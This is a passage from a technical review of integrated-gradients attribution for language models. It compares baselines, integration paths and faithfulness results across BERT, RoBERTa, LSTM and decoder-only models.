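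For probabilities, the criterion can be misleading. When a classifier chooses among 1,000 kinds of object, a near-zero probability of "elephant" leaves many possibilities open, but in a two-class model, a near-zero probability of "positive" means that the model assigns a probability near one to "negative". *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) instead places the baseline where the model's decision would switch, usually at a probability of 0.5 when there are two classes.

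A baseline can contain evidence even when the model's output for it is exactly 0.5. "The acting is superb but the plot is dreadful" might produce that output because its strong praise and criticism cancel out. Attribution scores relative to that sentence would partly reflect both. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with an image of a microscope, altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. They conclude that a baseline should also convey a complete absence of signal.

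Many inputs produce the same output, so choosing a baseline requires further conditions. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes the closest input on the decision boundary that still resembles real data. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) similarly recommends a plausible input that resembles the original but no longer contains evidence for the class. In a review, such a baseline might replace "exciting" with "watchable" and keep every other word. The unchanged words would then all score zero. These scores suit someone who asks what would have to change, but not someone looking for every word the model used.

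The best baseline by this criterion also depends on the model. Aghababaei and colleagues tested four baselines on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. Its scale runs from negative to positive, so an output of zero is neutral. The zero vector gave the output closest to zero at almost every text length, ahead of [MASK], [PAD] and the vocabulary mean. For long texts, the mean gave the output furthest from zero, yet it did about as well as the zero vector on erasure metrics. A baseline output near zero makes the sum of the scores easier to interpret, but it seems a poor guide to how faithful their ranking is.

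### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), replaces the single baseline with a distribution D. It repeatedly draws a baseline b from D and a random point on the path from b to the input, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{EG}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_{ij} - b_{ij})\, \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}} \right]$$

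No single value is now automatically treated as unimportant, because an entry that matches one baseline will differ from others. Completeness now means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over D. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes, in the context of bank forecasts, that such scores explain the difference from an expected output rather than from the output at one specific reference.

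However, averaging does not fully remove the blind spot. In a linear model, averaging w · (xᵢ − b) over many baselines gives the same result as using their mean as a single baseline. If the baseline tokens have an average score of 2, the three tokens from the opening example again receive 1, −1 and −3, and any token whose own score is 2 receives zero. Expected gradients can therefore differ from the single-baseline result only to the extent that the model is nonlinear.

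Averaging over baselines drawn from D still requires choosing D, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether this only postpones the problem. For text, drawing each token at random from the vocabulary produces incoherent text. Real texts make sensible baselines, but they differ in length, and there is no natural reason to compare the fifth word of one with the fifth word of another. Even for tabular data, where features correspond across examples, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) found no baseline that was always best.

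### Paths that stay close to real words

A good baseline fixes only one end of the path. Halfway between [PAD] and "good" lies a vector that may be far from every word in the vocabulary. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points may be misleading, because the model never learned to process them. Their method builds a path that stays closer to real words:

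1. Starting from the input word, search its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor word.
2. Check each entry of the anchor's embedding. Keep it if it lies between the entries of the input word and the baseline. Otherwise, replace it with a value 1/m of the way from the word to the baseline, where m is the number of steps.
3. Use the corrected vector as the next point on the path, and continue the search from the anchor.

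For example, let the word be (4, 2), the baseline (0, 0), the anchor (3, 5) and m = 10. The 3 lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. The 5 does not lie between 0 and 2, so it becomes 1.8, and the path goes through (3, 1.8). One version of the method picks the anchor that needs the smallest correction, and another picks the anchor with the most entries already in range. The attribution is the sum of each gradient times the step to the next point:

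$$\mathrm{DIG}_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_{ij}} \left( x_{ij}^{(k+1)} - x_{ij}^{(k)} \right)$$

Sanyal and Ren measure the average distance from the points on a path to the nearest vocabulary embedding. For BERT on SST2, this distance was 0.302 on the straight path, and 0.249 and 0.173 on the paths from the two versions of their method. They require every entry of the embedding to move steadily towards the baseline so that the sum can approximate an integral. Completeness doesn't need this condition, because the integral of the gradient along any smooth path equals the difference in output between its ends.

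Because anchors can stray and leave the points unevenly spaced, Sinha Roy and Kundu first mark equally spaced points on the straight line and then look for an anchor near each one. This reduced the median completeness error for BERT from 110% to 15% on IMDB and from 44% to 26% on SST2. These errors are still well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues consider achievable on a straight path, so staying close to real words makes the sum less accurate.

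### Moving one word at a time

In all these methods, the tokens travel together, so an intermediate text may mean something quite different from the original even if each point is close to a word. Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients moves only one word and keeps the others at their real values. The baseline x̄⁽ⁱ⁾ for word i is the original text with that word replaced by [MASK]. Completeness then holds for each word separately:

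$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = f(x) - f\big(\bar{x}^{(i)}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the effect of masking word i. Since the method sums over the dimensions and then divides every score in the text by the same number, exact integration would rank words in the same order as masking them one at a time. Running the model once on the full text and once for each masked word would give that ranking without gradients. The integral adds only the separate entries of the attribution vector.

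The intermediate texts stay close to the original, but moving one word at a time brings back a form of saturation. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either word alone is enough for a confident negative label. Masking one barely changes the output, so both score close to zero. Ordinary integrated gradients moves both words together and splits the attribution between them.

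For the same reason, the scores no longer add up to the difference in the model's output between the full text and a fully masked one. For BERT on SST2, Enguehard reports a discrepancy of 4.82 for the sequential method before normalisation, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients with the same 50 steps. The ordinary method's discrepancy falls to 0.055 with 250 steps. More steps cannot eliminate the sequential method's discrepancy, because it comes from interactions between words.

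### Do completeness and distant gradients matter?

A more basic objection is that completeness may not be worth having. It makes the scores sum to the change in output between baseline and input, but a developer often wants to know what would happen if the input changed a little. For example, suppose two models each take a single input, which moves from a baseline of 0 to 2. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 1.5 and then falls to 1. Integrated gradients gives the input a score of 1 in both cases, although a further small increase would raise the first output and probably lower the second.

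*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general limit on methods that satisfy completeness and score each feature separately when the model has no interactions between features. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. For moderately rich classes of models, we cannot conclude without strong extra assumptions that their scores predict the effect of changing a feature better than random guessing.

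Completeness is useful because it gives the scores a common unit and fixes their sum, although large positive and negative scores can still cancel. A score of 0.2 then means a share of 0.2 in a stated change of output, which is a legitimate way to describe that change. The score is unsuitable for predicting the effect of an edit, which a developer can measure directly by making the edit and rerunning the model.

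A related objection is that gradients near the baseline should not count, because they describe the model's response to inputs it will never receive, yet they can dominate the result. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines an image classifier whose output rose early on the path from a black image and then levelled off, so most of the attribution came from very dark images. Liu and colleagues report a similar problem with a zero baseline in a decoder-only model. In their example, large gradients near zero gave the early tokens of the prompt too much weight and obscured "Columbia", the word that settled the meaning.

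## How much does the baseline change faithfulness scores?

The choice of baseline can determine whether integrated gradients finds the decisive token in a text. On one planted-shortcut task, changing BERT's baseline from [PAD] to [MASK] raised precision from 0.28 to 0.99. But in a RoBERTa model that scores texts for agency, four baselines gave similar results, and [MASK] was the worst. The published figures rule out some explanations for this conflict, but not all.

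### Planted tokens in BERT and an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues varied the baseline in their shortcut experiments. The table gives BERT's precision with 1,000 integration steps. Each cell lists the values for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair rules, in that order.

| Output and baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, [MASK] | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 |
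| Logit, zero | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| Logit, [PAD] | 0.79, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.46, 0.18 |
| Probability, [MASK] | 0.48, 0.48, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.29 |
| Probability, zero | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| Probability, [PAD] | 0.81, 0.18, 0.10 | 0.21, 0.31, 0.14 | 0.16, 0.37, 0.12 |

With logits, [MASK] averaged 0.66 over the nine combinations of dataset and rule, compared with 0.44 for zero and 0.36 for [PAD]. It did at least as well as zero in all nine. [PAD] scored highest only for single tokens in SST2, and for ordered pairs in the same dataset it fell to 0.14, close to chance. Because these results come from one trained copy of each model, this variation may reflect the particular training run as much as the [PAD] embedding. Even with [MASK], integrated gradients scored well below the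 L2 norm of the gradient, which averaged 0.98.

The LSTM was less sensitive to the baseline. It has no [MASK] token, so Bastings and colleagues used UNK instead. With logits, the averages were 0.88 for zero, 0.84 for UNK and 0.82 for [PAD], and all three found single planted tokens at least 99% of the time. The largest gap was for ordered pairs in the toxicity data, where zero reached 0.95 and [PAD] only 0.67. Zero was slightly better than the other baselines for the LSTM, although it was a poor choice for BERT.

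Switching from logits to probabilities removed most of [MASK]'s lead over zero in BERT. [MASK]'s average fell from 0.66 to 0.46, compared with 0.44 for zero, and it did worse than zero in five of the nine combinations. These experiments therefore support [MASK] over zero only for logits. The output matters because of the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when the probability p is 0.99, so attributions for a probability come mostly from the part of the path where the classifier is undecided. The embeddings there are typically blends of real words and [MASK], which may be why the scores are less reliable.

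### Low scores or wrong signs?

A method can miss a planted token by giving it either a score near zero or a large score with the wrong sign. Bastings and colleagues ranked tokens by signed score, from the strongest evidence for the prediction to the strongest evidence against it, so a large score with the wrong sign puts the token at the bottom.

Their averages reveal which of these happened. For a single planted token, let P be the precision and R the mean rank. The token has rank 1 in a share P of the texts, so its average rank r in the remaining texts follows from

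$$R = P \cdot 1 + (1 - P)\, r \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{R - P}{1 - P}$$

For BERT with logits and a zero baseline, this gives:

| | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mean rank | 16 | 105 | 33 |
| Average rank when missed | 22 | 255 | 55 |
| Approximate tokens per text | 21 | 239 | 53 |

The last row comes from the mean rank of random scores on the LSTM, since that rank is about half the length of a text. BERT splits some words into pieces, so its texts are somewhat longer. When integrated gradients with the zero baseline missed the planted token, they apparently ranked it at or near the bottom. This suggests that they often gave the right token a large score with the wrong sign. Ranking by absolute value would probably have found many of these tokens.

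With [MASK], the wrong signs largely disappeared. The planted token's mean rank was 2 in SST2, 1 in IMDB and 4 in the toxicity data. With [PAD], its mean rank was 120 in IMDB but 3 in the toxicity data, slightly better than with [MASK]. Precision with [PAD] in the toxicity data was still only 0.36, and the planted token usually ranked just below the top in those comments.

Results for RoBERTa also point to a problem with signs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned it on texts with a random share of tokens masked, so that masked texts would be familiar to the model. They then masked the highest-scoring tokens in stages, recalculating the scores after each stage, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from masking random tokens. A positive result means that the scores did better than chance:

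| | SST2, signed | SST2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |

bAbI-2 is a set of questions about short artificial stories. For gradient × input, absolute values did better on both datasets, and on SST2 the signed scores did worse than chance. For integrated gradients, the signed scores did better. When the signs are right, a signed ranking removes only evidence for the prediction, whereas an absolute ranking also removes evidence against it, which partly cancels the effect. Signed scores have an advantage in this test, as Madsen and colleagues point out, because they can push the model towards the opposite label.

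### [MASK] against [PAD] in three encoders

Enguehard compared [MASK] and [PAD] on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each model had versions fine-tuned on SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews. The comparison includes both ordinary integrated gradients and the sequential version, which moves one word at a time. This makes it possible to separate the gain from the baseline from the gain from the new path. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results with the top 20% of tokens were:

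| | Comprehensiveness, [PAD] | Comprehensiveness, [MASK] | Sufficiency, [PAD] | Sufficiency, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 0.194 | 0.386 | 0.278 | 0.205 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.393 | 0.413 | 0.181 | 0.165 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, changing the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK] doubled comprehensiveness. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.106 (BERT on Rotten Tomatoes) and 0.348 (DistilBERT on IMDB). Keeping [PAD] but switching to the sequential path improved comprehensiveness by almost the same amount, 0.199 on average. But when the baseline was already [MASK], the sequential path added only 0.027, and it did worse than the ordinary path in two of the nine combinations.

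This makes sense if the trouble comes from filling the whole text with unfamiliar embeddings. The sequential method puts only one [PAD] into an otherwise normal sentence, so it matters less which token stands for the missing word. Enguehard concludes that preserving the meaning of the sentence is key to good explanations. The averages support this for [PAD], but using [MASK] gives most of the benefit without changing the path. The sequential method is also much slower, because it needs a separate path for every word. It took about five days on 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT, while replacing [PAD] with [MASK] adds no computing time.

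Changing the baseline also reverses the comparison between ordinary integrated gradients and discretized integrated gradients, a variant whose path stays closer to real words. Sanyal and Ren reported that their discretized method beat the ordinary one. In Enguehard's runs, the discretized method had higher comprehensiveness than the ordinary one in all nine combinations with [PAD] as the baseline, but lower in all nine with [MASK].

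Part of the reported advantage of the uniform version of that method may also come from the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu used [MASK] for their own method. Their comprehensiveness figures for ordinary integrated gradients on SST2, 0.248 for DistilBERT and 0.237 for BERT, nearly match Enguehard's results with [PAD] (0.251 and 0.235), so they may have used [PAD] for the ordinary method. If so, their comparison combines the effects of a better baseline and a better path. Their method scored 0.389 and 0.293, lower than the 0.445 and 0.345 that Enguehard obtained with the ordinary path and [MASK].

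Gradient × input provides a check on Enguehard's figures because it uses neither token as a baseline, so its results should be the same in both sets of runs. Its comprehensiveness changed by less than 0.01 and its sufficiency by less than 0.03, but its log-odds changed much more, from −0.454 to −0.263 for BERT on SST2. The log-odds test itself seems to have changed between the runs, perhaps because it replaced the top words with a different token. The improvement in log-odds with [MASK] is therefore weaker evidence than the improvements in comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

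### A regression model on which [MASK] did worst

Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines (zero, [MASK], [PAD] and the vocabulary mean) on their RoBERTa model of agency, using 300 steps. The test texts were tweets about Covid-19, IMDB sentences, sentences from accounts of verbal aggression, and very short tweets. For each text, they removed or kept between 10% and 85% of the tokens and measured the change in the agency score.

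The baseline had only a weak effect on faithfulness scores. Zero, [PAD] and the mean performed about equally well, while [MASK] had the lowest comprehensiveness on all four datasets. It also had the worst sufficiency, at least when few tokens remained. The difference was small but statistically significant. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero because it was among the best on these metrics and its output was usually the closest to neutral.

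With that zero baseline, the sequential path generally did no better than the ordinary one. It improved only comprehensiveness on very short texts, and it took about ten times as long (4.66 seconds per text against 0.45). A thesis version of the study by Aghababaei and colleagues describes the sequential method as slightly ahead overall, so any difference must be small. This fits Enguehard's results, in which the sequential path helped a lot with a poor baseline but little with a good one.

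In at least one model, [PAD] gives a more neutral baseline output than zero vectors. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) examined a cross-encoder, which reads a search query and a document together and judges whether the document is relevant. The paper measured the average gap between the "relevant" and "non-relevant" outputs over 1,000 examples. The gap was 1 for the original texts, 0.67 with zero vectors and 0.21 with [PAD], so the paper used [PAD]. When only the query tokens were replaced, the gap stayed at 1 with either baseline. By completeness, attributions from such a baseline would add up to about zero on average, even though relevance should depend on the query.

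### More steps reduce the error but barely change the ranking

Aghababaei and colleagues also measured the integration error of each baseline. If aᵢ is the score of token i, the error is

$$\mathrm{AE} = \left| \frac{\sum_i a_i - \big(f(x) - f(b)\big)}{f(x) - f(b)} \right|$$

[MASK] had the lowest error, closely followed by zero, while [PAD] and the mean had the highest. In the thesis version, zero and [MASK] share first place and the mean is last.

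The baseline with the worst rankings thus had the smallest integration error. This is possible because the error measures only how accurately the sum approximates the integral. If the output changes at a constant rate along the path, a single step gives exact scores, even if the baseline represents an absent token poorly.

The denominator also complicates comparisons between baselines. Suppose a text has an agency score of 0.30 and the sum of the attributions is off by 0.01. The error is 3% if the baseline's output is 0, but 20% if that output is 0.25. Part of the difference between baselines may therefore come from their outputs rather than from the shape of the path.

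Extra steps reduce the error without doing much for faithfulness:

- Aghababaei and colleagues tried between 50 and 1,000 steps. The error fell until about 300 and then levelled off, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency were nearly identical from 50 steps onwards.
- In Enguehard's runs with BERT on SST2, going from 50 to 250 steps raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352.
- Bastings and colleagues found that going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed the LSTM's precision by at most about 0.03. In BERT, the only larger changes came with [MASK], probabilities and the token-in-context rule, where precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 in SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 in IMDB.

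This is probably because erasure metrics and precision depend only on how the tokens rank by score. Small numerical errors change the scores but rarely change the ranking. For the exceptions in BERT, the probability may change within a part of the path too short for 100 steps to sample well.

### Why do the results for [MASK] conflict?

The three main comparisons differ in several respects at once:

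| | Bastings and colleagues | Enguehard | Aghababaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT and LSTM classifiers | BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers | RoBERTa regressor |
| Output explained | Logit or probability | Sentiment score | Agency score |
| Ranking | Signed | Signed, judging by the formula | Absolute |
| [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline | Kept | Not specified | Kept |
| Test | Finding planted tokens | Masking tokens | Deleting tokens |
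| Result for [MASK] | Best for BERT with logits | Better than [PAD] | Worst of four |

RoBERTa alone cannot explain the reversal, because Enguehard's RoBERTa classifiers had higher comprehensiveness with [MASK] than with [PAD] on all three datasets (for example, 0.441 against 0.169 on IMDB). Special tokens cannot explain the conflict with Bastings and colleagues either, since both studies kept [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline. The output at the baseline is also an unlikely cause, since it predicted faithfulness poorly in the agency model.

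One plausible explanation for the zero baseline's better scores in the agency model is the ranking by absolute value. If a zero baseline tends to find the right tokens but give them the wrong sign, as the ranks in BERT suggest, absolute values would hide the error.

Another difference may be the path from the baseline to the input. The code of Aghababaei and colleagues scales only the word embeddings, and the model adds position embeddings at full strength at every step. The summed embedding therefore never reaches zero, where layer normalisation would cause a sudden jump. The low integration error supports this reading. In BERT, Bastings and colleagues' zero baseline gave the same precision as gradient × input, so integrating along the path seems to have added nothing. The two studies may have used the same name for baselines that behave very differently.

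It is harder to explain why [MASK] fell behind [PAD]. The absolute ranking may have narrowed the differences between baselines, but there is no obvious reason for it to put [MASK] last. The agency model's task and training could also matter, since fine-tuning may change how a model responds to a text full of [MASK] tokens.

Another possible explanation is that the erasure test favours a baseline that matches the token it inserts. Aghababaei and colleagues deleted tokens instead of replacing them, so none of their baselines could benefit in this way. But this advantage cannot be the only reason [MASK] succeeded elsewhere, because the shortcut experiments did not remove any tokens.

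The [PAD] embedding may also differ between models. Enguehard describes it as a vector of zeros, which would make the [PAD] and zero baselines identical. But the two baselines gave different precision in BERT and different outputs in the agency model, so the [PAD] embedding was not a vector of zeros in either model.

The agency model's sufficiency results have a separate weakness that makes them less trustworthy than its comprehensiveness results. Because [CLS] and [SEP] equal their baseline, they always score zero. The published code for the sufficiency test keeps only the tokens with the highest absolute scores, so it normally drops both markers, including the one used to make the model's prediction. This affects all four baselines, so it probably doesn't explain why [MASK] ranks last.

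All three studies used signed sums as token scores, even where they later took absolute values, so their results may not carry over to the L2 norm. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* found that the L2 norm did slightly better than the mean on comprehensiveness for integrated gradients, including when the output was the loss. Testing both aggregation methods with the baselines that Bastings and colleagues used would show whether [MASK] keeps its lead. If the zero baseline does worse in BERT mainly because it gives tokens the wrong sign, taking a norm could remove much of that lead, because a norm discards signs.

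## Do the findings hold for decoder-only language models?

Researchers have retested only some of the encoder findings on decoder-only models. Gradient norms still do well, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline often does worse than methods that need much less computation. None of the experiments described below compares a signed sum with a norm of the same attribution vector, so they do not show whether the signed mean fails as badly as it does in BERT.

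### What changes in a decoder-only model

A two-class classifier has one logit to explain, whereas a decoder-only model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If z_v is the logit of vocabulary token v and p_v its probability, the log-probability of the next token t has the gradient

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

If nudging an input token raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. The gradient of log p_t is then zero, even though the gradient of z_t may be large. Logit and probability gradients can therefore rank tokens differently in a decoder-only model, although they gave the same ranking in the two-class model.

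Attention also works differently in decoder-only models, because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token is therefore the only one that every position can attend to. Many models put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of what those tokens mean. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so when no earlier token is relevant, the weight goes to a position that is always available.

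In decoder-only models that use RMSNorm, the gradient's entries don't have to sum to zero, so the signed mean of the raw gradient might do less badly than in BERT. Most decoder-only models also have no [MASK] token, which was the best baseline for BERT in several experiments.

### Gradient norms with and without the embedding

In work first released in January 2026 and since revised, Liu and colleagues compared attribution methods on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets:

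- LAMBADA consists of narrative passages whose last word people can guess only from the wider context.
- IWSLT2017 consists of German passages from TED talks with English translations. The model sees the German text and most of the translation, and predicts the translation's final token.

They replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct final token. Their version of AOPC weights the three changes by 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and a more negative value is better. Each cell below gives the LAMBADA result first and the translation result second. The standard errors are 0.01 to 0.02.

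| | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Gradient norm (Semantic Scope) | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.26, −0.30 | −1.19, −1.04 | −1.28, −1.04 | −1.30, −1.06 | −1.32, −1.09 | −1.32, −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.23, −0.19 | −0.69, −0.61 | −1.12, −0.77 | −1.16, −0.78 | −1.17, −0.76 | −1.17, −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35, −0.25 | −1.71, −1.36 | −1.72, −1.35 | −1.68, −1.24 | −1.86, −1.38 | −1.77, −1.38 |
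| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29, −0.20 | −1.39, −1.12 | −1.39, −1.11 | −1.34, −1.01 | −1.55, −1.20 | −1.41, −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42, −0.41 | −0.69, −0.87 | −1.56, −1.36 | −1.64, −1.30 | −1.66, −1.29 | −1.67, −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29, −0.18 | −1.50, −1.34 | −1.70, −1.17 | −1.78, −1.06 | −1.78, −0.99 | −1.81, −1.20 |

Semantic Scope is the L2 norm of the gradient of the correct token's logit. Semantic Scope and gradient × input each do better in six of the twelve settings, and their averages are almost equal (−1.28 and −1.30). The better method depends on the model family. Semantic Scope leads in all four Llama settings, though by at most 0.04, and gradient × input leads in all four Qwen settings. In Gemma, Semantic Scope leads on LAMBADA and gradient × input leads on translation.

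The shortcut experiments on BERT found a large gap between gradient scores with and without multiplication by the embedding. Liu and colleagues do not find this gap, but the BERT experiments used the dot product, while they take the L2 norm of the entrywise product. Their comparison therefore tests only whether multiplying by the embedding helps when the score is a norm.

The two norms also did almost equally well in BERT, in the masking experiment of Atanasova and colleagues on e-SNLI. The close results in decoder-only models therefore don't indicate that these models behave differently from encoders, and they provide no evidence about signed sums.

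### Changing the target and keeping the norm

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope are also L2 norms of a gradient, but they don't explain the correct token's logit. Fisher Scope, the KL-based score, explains the whole next-token distribution. It measures how strongly an input token can move the model's final hidden state in the direction that changes the distribution most. Temperature Scope explains the length of that hidden state. Lengthening the state without changing its direction scales up all the logits by the same factor, which makes the distribution more sharply peaked.

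One of the two has the best or joint-best average in eleven of the twelve settings. This is surprising because the test measures the log-probability of the correct token, which neither of them uses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the prompt tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on.

Another possible reason for Fisher Scope's advantage over Semantic Scope is that Semantic Scope gives credit to tokens that raise all the logits by the same amount. Fisher Scope ignores such shifts because they leave the distribution unchanged.

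Paired tests showed a significant advantage over the best rival method in ten settings, with average differences between 0.03 and 0.16. The variant tested was always Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope, so these tests do not support the plain gradient norm over gradient × input. Liu and colleagues also chose the best of their three variants using the same results they then tested, which may exaggerate the advantage a little.

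Both variants suit cases where there is no single right next token to explain, such as a translation with several good wordings. Using up to 256 directions in Fisher Scope instead of one improved the results only slightly, and each extra direction needs another backward pass.

### A gradient norm against a dot product

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing signed scores. The models had to infer a rule from a series of examples. Most examples fit two rules, and one key example shows which is right. For instance, "aa → aaaa" fits both adding two letters and doubling, but "vvv → vvvvv" fits only adding two. The test is whether an attribution method ranks the key example first, or at least in the top two.

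The study fine-tuned six Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the tasks and kept only the questions that the models answered correctly. Each example's score was the sum of its token scores. The L1 norm of the gradient usually did better than the dot product of gradient and embedding, especially at placing the key example in the top two. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the lowest accuracy of the three on all six tasks. Using the highest token score in each example instead of the sum gave the same overall pattern, so the result does not depend on summing norms over longer examples.

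Unlike the norm, the dot product multiplies the gradient by the embedding and lets positive and negative entries cancel. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the embedding, arguing that its length mostly reflects general properties of a word, such as its frequency, which do not help in their artificial tasks. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because Liu and colleagues found that multiplying by the embedding did little harm when both scores were norms. Cancellation may matter more. Taking a norm of the entrywise product of gradient and embedding on Ye and colleagues' tasks would distinguish between the two explanations.

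The key example is also an imperfect standard. In one task, the model had to copy either the character in a certain position or the character that differed from the rest. Without the key example, Gemma-2-2B answered 98% of the questions correctly when the position rule was right, but only 0.5% when the other rule was right. It evidently used the position rule by default. When that default gave the right answer, a faithful method could reasonably give the key example a low score.

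Three of the six tasks were hard for every method, and gradient methods tended to do worse in larger models. They also struggled when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Ye and colleagues tested this on one task with an instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model:

| | Key example ranked first | Key example in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of gradient | 12.4% | 37.6% |
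| Dot product | 14.9% | 29.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% |
| Removing each example | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 20% |

Between 23% (dot product) and 82% (removal) of the attribution went to the written reasoning instead of the examples. Once the rule appears in the reasoning, the final answer may depend little on the example that revealed it. Explaining the answer of a model that reasons in writing may therefore require tracing the answer back to the reasoning, then the reasoning back to the prompt.

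### Why a path from zero favours early tokens

Integrated gradients did much worse than gradient × input in some of the tests by Liu and colleagues. On LAMBADA, where lower scores are better, it scored −0.69 against −1.12 in Llama-3.2 3B, and −0.69 against −1.56 in Gemma-3 1B. Both methods used the L2 norm to compute token scores, so the difference comes from the integration path.

To see what went wrong, they plotted the gradient norm of each token at several points between the zero baseline and the real prompt. About 1% of the way from the baseline, the gradients were largest at the start of the prompt and fell roughly exponentially with position, as one would expect from attention sinks. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The words that seemed to decide the prediction had the largest gradients only near the real prompt.

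The gradients near zero were also much larger than those near the real prompt, so they dominated the average. Normalisation probably contributes, because a change of fixed size has more effect when the embedding is small. Suppose an early token has a gradient of 30 at the first of 20 points on the path and 0.5 at the other 19, while a decisive word has a gradient of 1 at the first point and 1.5 at the others. The averages are 1.98 and 1.48. If their embeddings are equally long and each gradient keeps its direction, the early token ranks first, even though the decisive word has the larger gradient at 19 of the 20 points.

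The 20 points in the benchmark start at 5% of the path, so they miss the region around 1% where the distortion was strongest. Using more steps would approximate the integral better, but it would also include that region and could make the ranking worse.

Integrating gradients along the path made almost no difference in Qwen. Integrated gradients and gradient × input differed by at most 0.01 in all four settings, and the same was true when Liu and colleagues replaced the top tokens with padding embeddings instead of zeros. This would happen if shrinking all the embeddings together barely changed the model's output, as with BERT's summed embeddings. Comparing the two methods' rankings token by token would be an easy check.

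Integrated gradients had the best score in only one setting, translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it reached −1.34 against −1.20 for Fisher Scope. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mix of local and global attention layers may explain this. But on the same dataset with Gemma-3 1B, a model from the same family, integrated gradients did worse than every method except random scores. Its lead with the 4B model also disappeared with padding embeddings, so the lead may depend more on the test than on the model.

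Ye and colleagues offer a different reason for the poor results of integrated gradients. In their tasks the prompt defines the rule, so a half-shrunken prompt may no longer express that rule, and gradients at that point may reflect some other behaviour. Their comparison also puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because they used it to explain only the probability of the right answer. They used the other methods to explain the difference between that probability and the probability of the answer under the wrong rule.

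Plain gradient norms are subject to position effects. In some of Ye and colleagues' tasks, every attribution method except the dot product favoured examples near the start or end of the prompt. Such scores may still be faithful, since a token that receives a lot of attention may really affect the output, but a developer can learn little from them about which part of the text's content mattered.

### Baselines without a [MASK] token

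Ye and colleagues compared the zero vector and the padding token as baselines in Gemma-2-2B. On all six tasks, attribution found the key example more often with the zero vector. They conclude that zero is the better choice for decoder-only models, but one small model and one kind of task are weak evidence for such a general rule.

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) instead use the embedding of the end-of-text token, which they describe as neutral. Its neutrality is doubtful because models learn a definite meaning for this token, and Liu and colleagues warn that start and end markers can act as attention sinks.

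Another option is to replace only the part of the prompt of interest. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take both images and text. Its baseline keeps the chat template and special tokens, but replaces the user's words with padding and the image with a black one. Template tokens at the start of the prompt are the same at both ends of the path, so they score zero. If one of them is an attention sink, it cannot absorb the attribution, which should reduce the problem with early tokens. But the padding still puts the model in an unfamiliar state.

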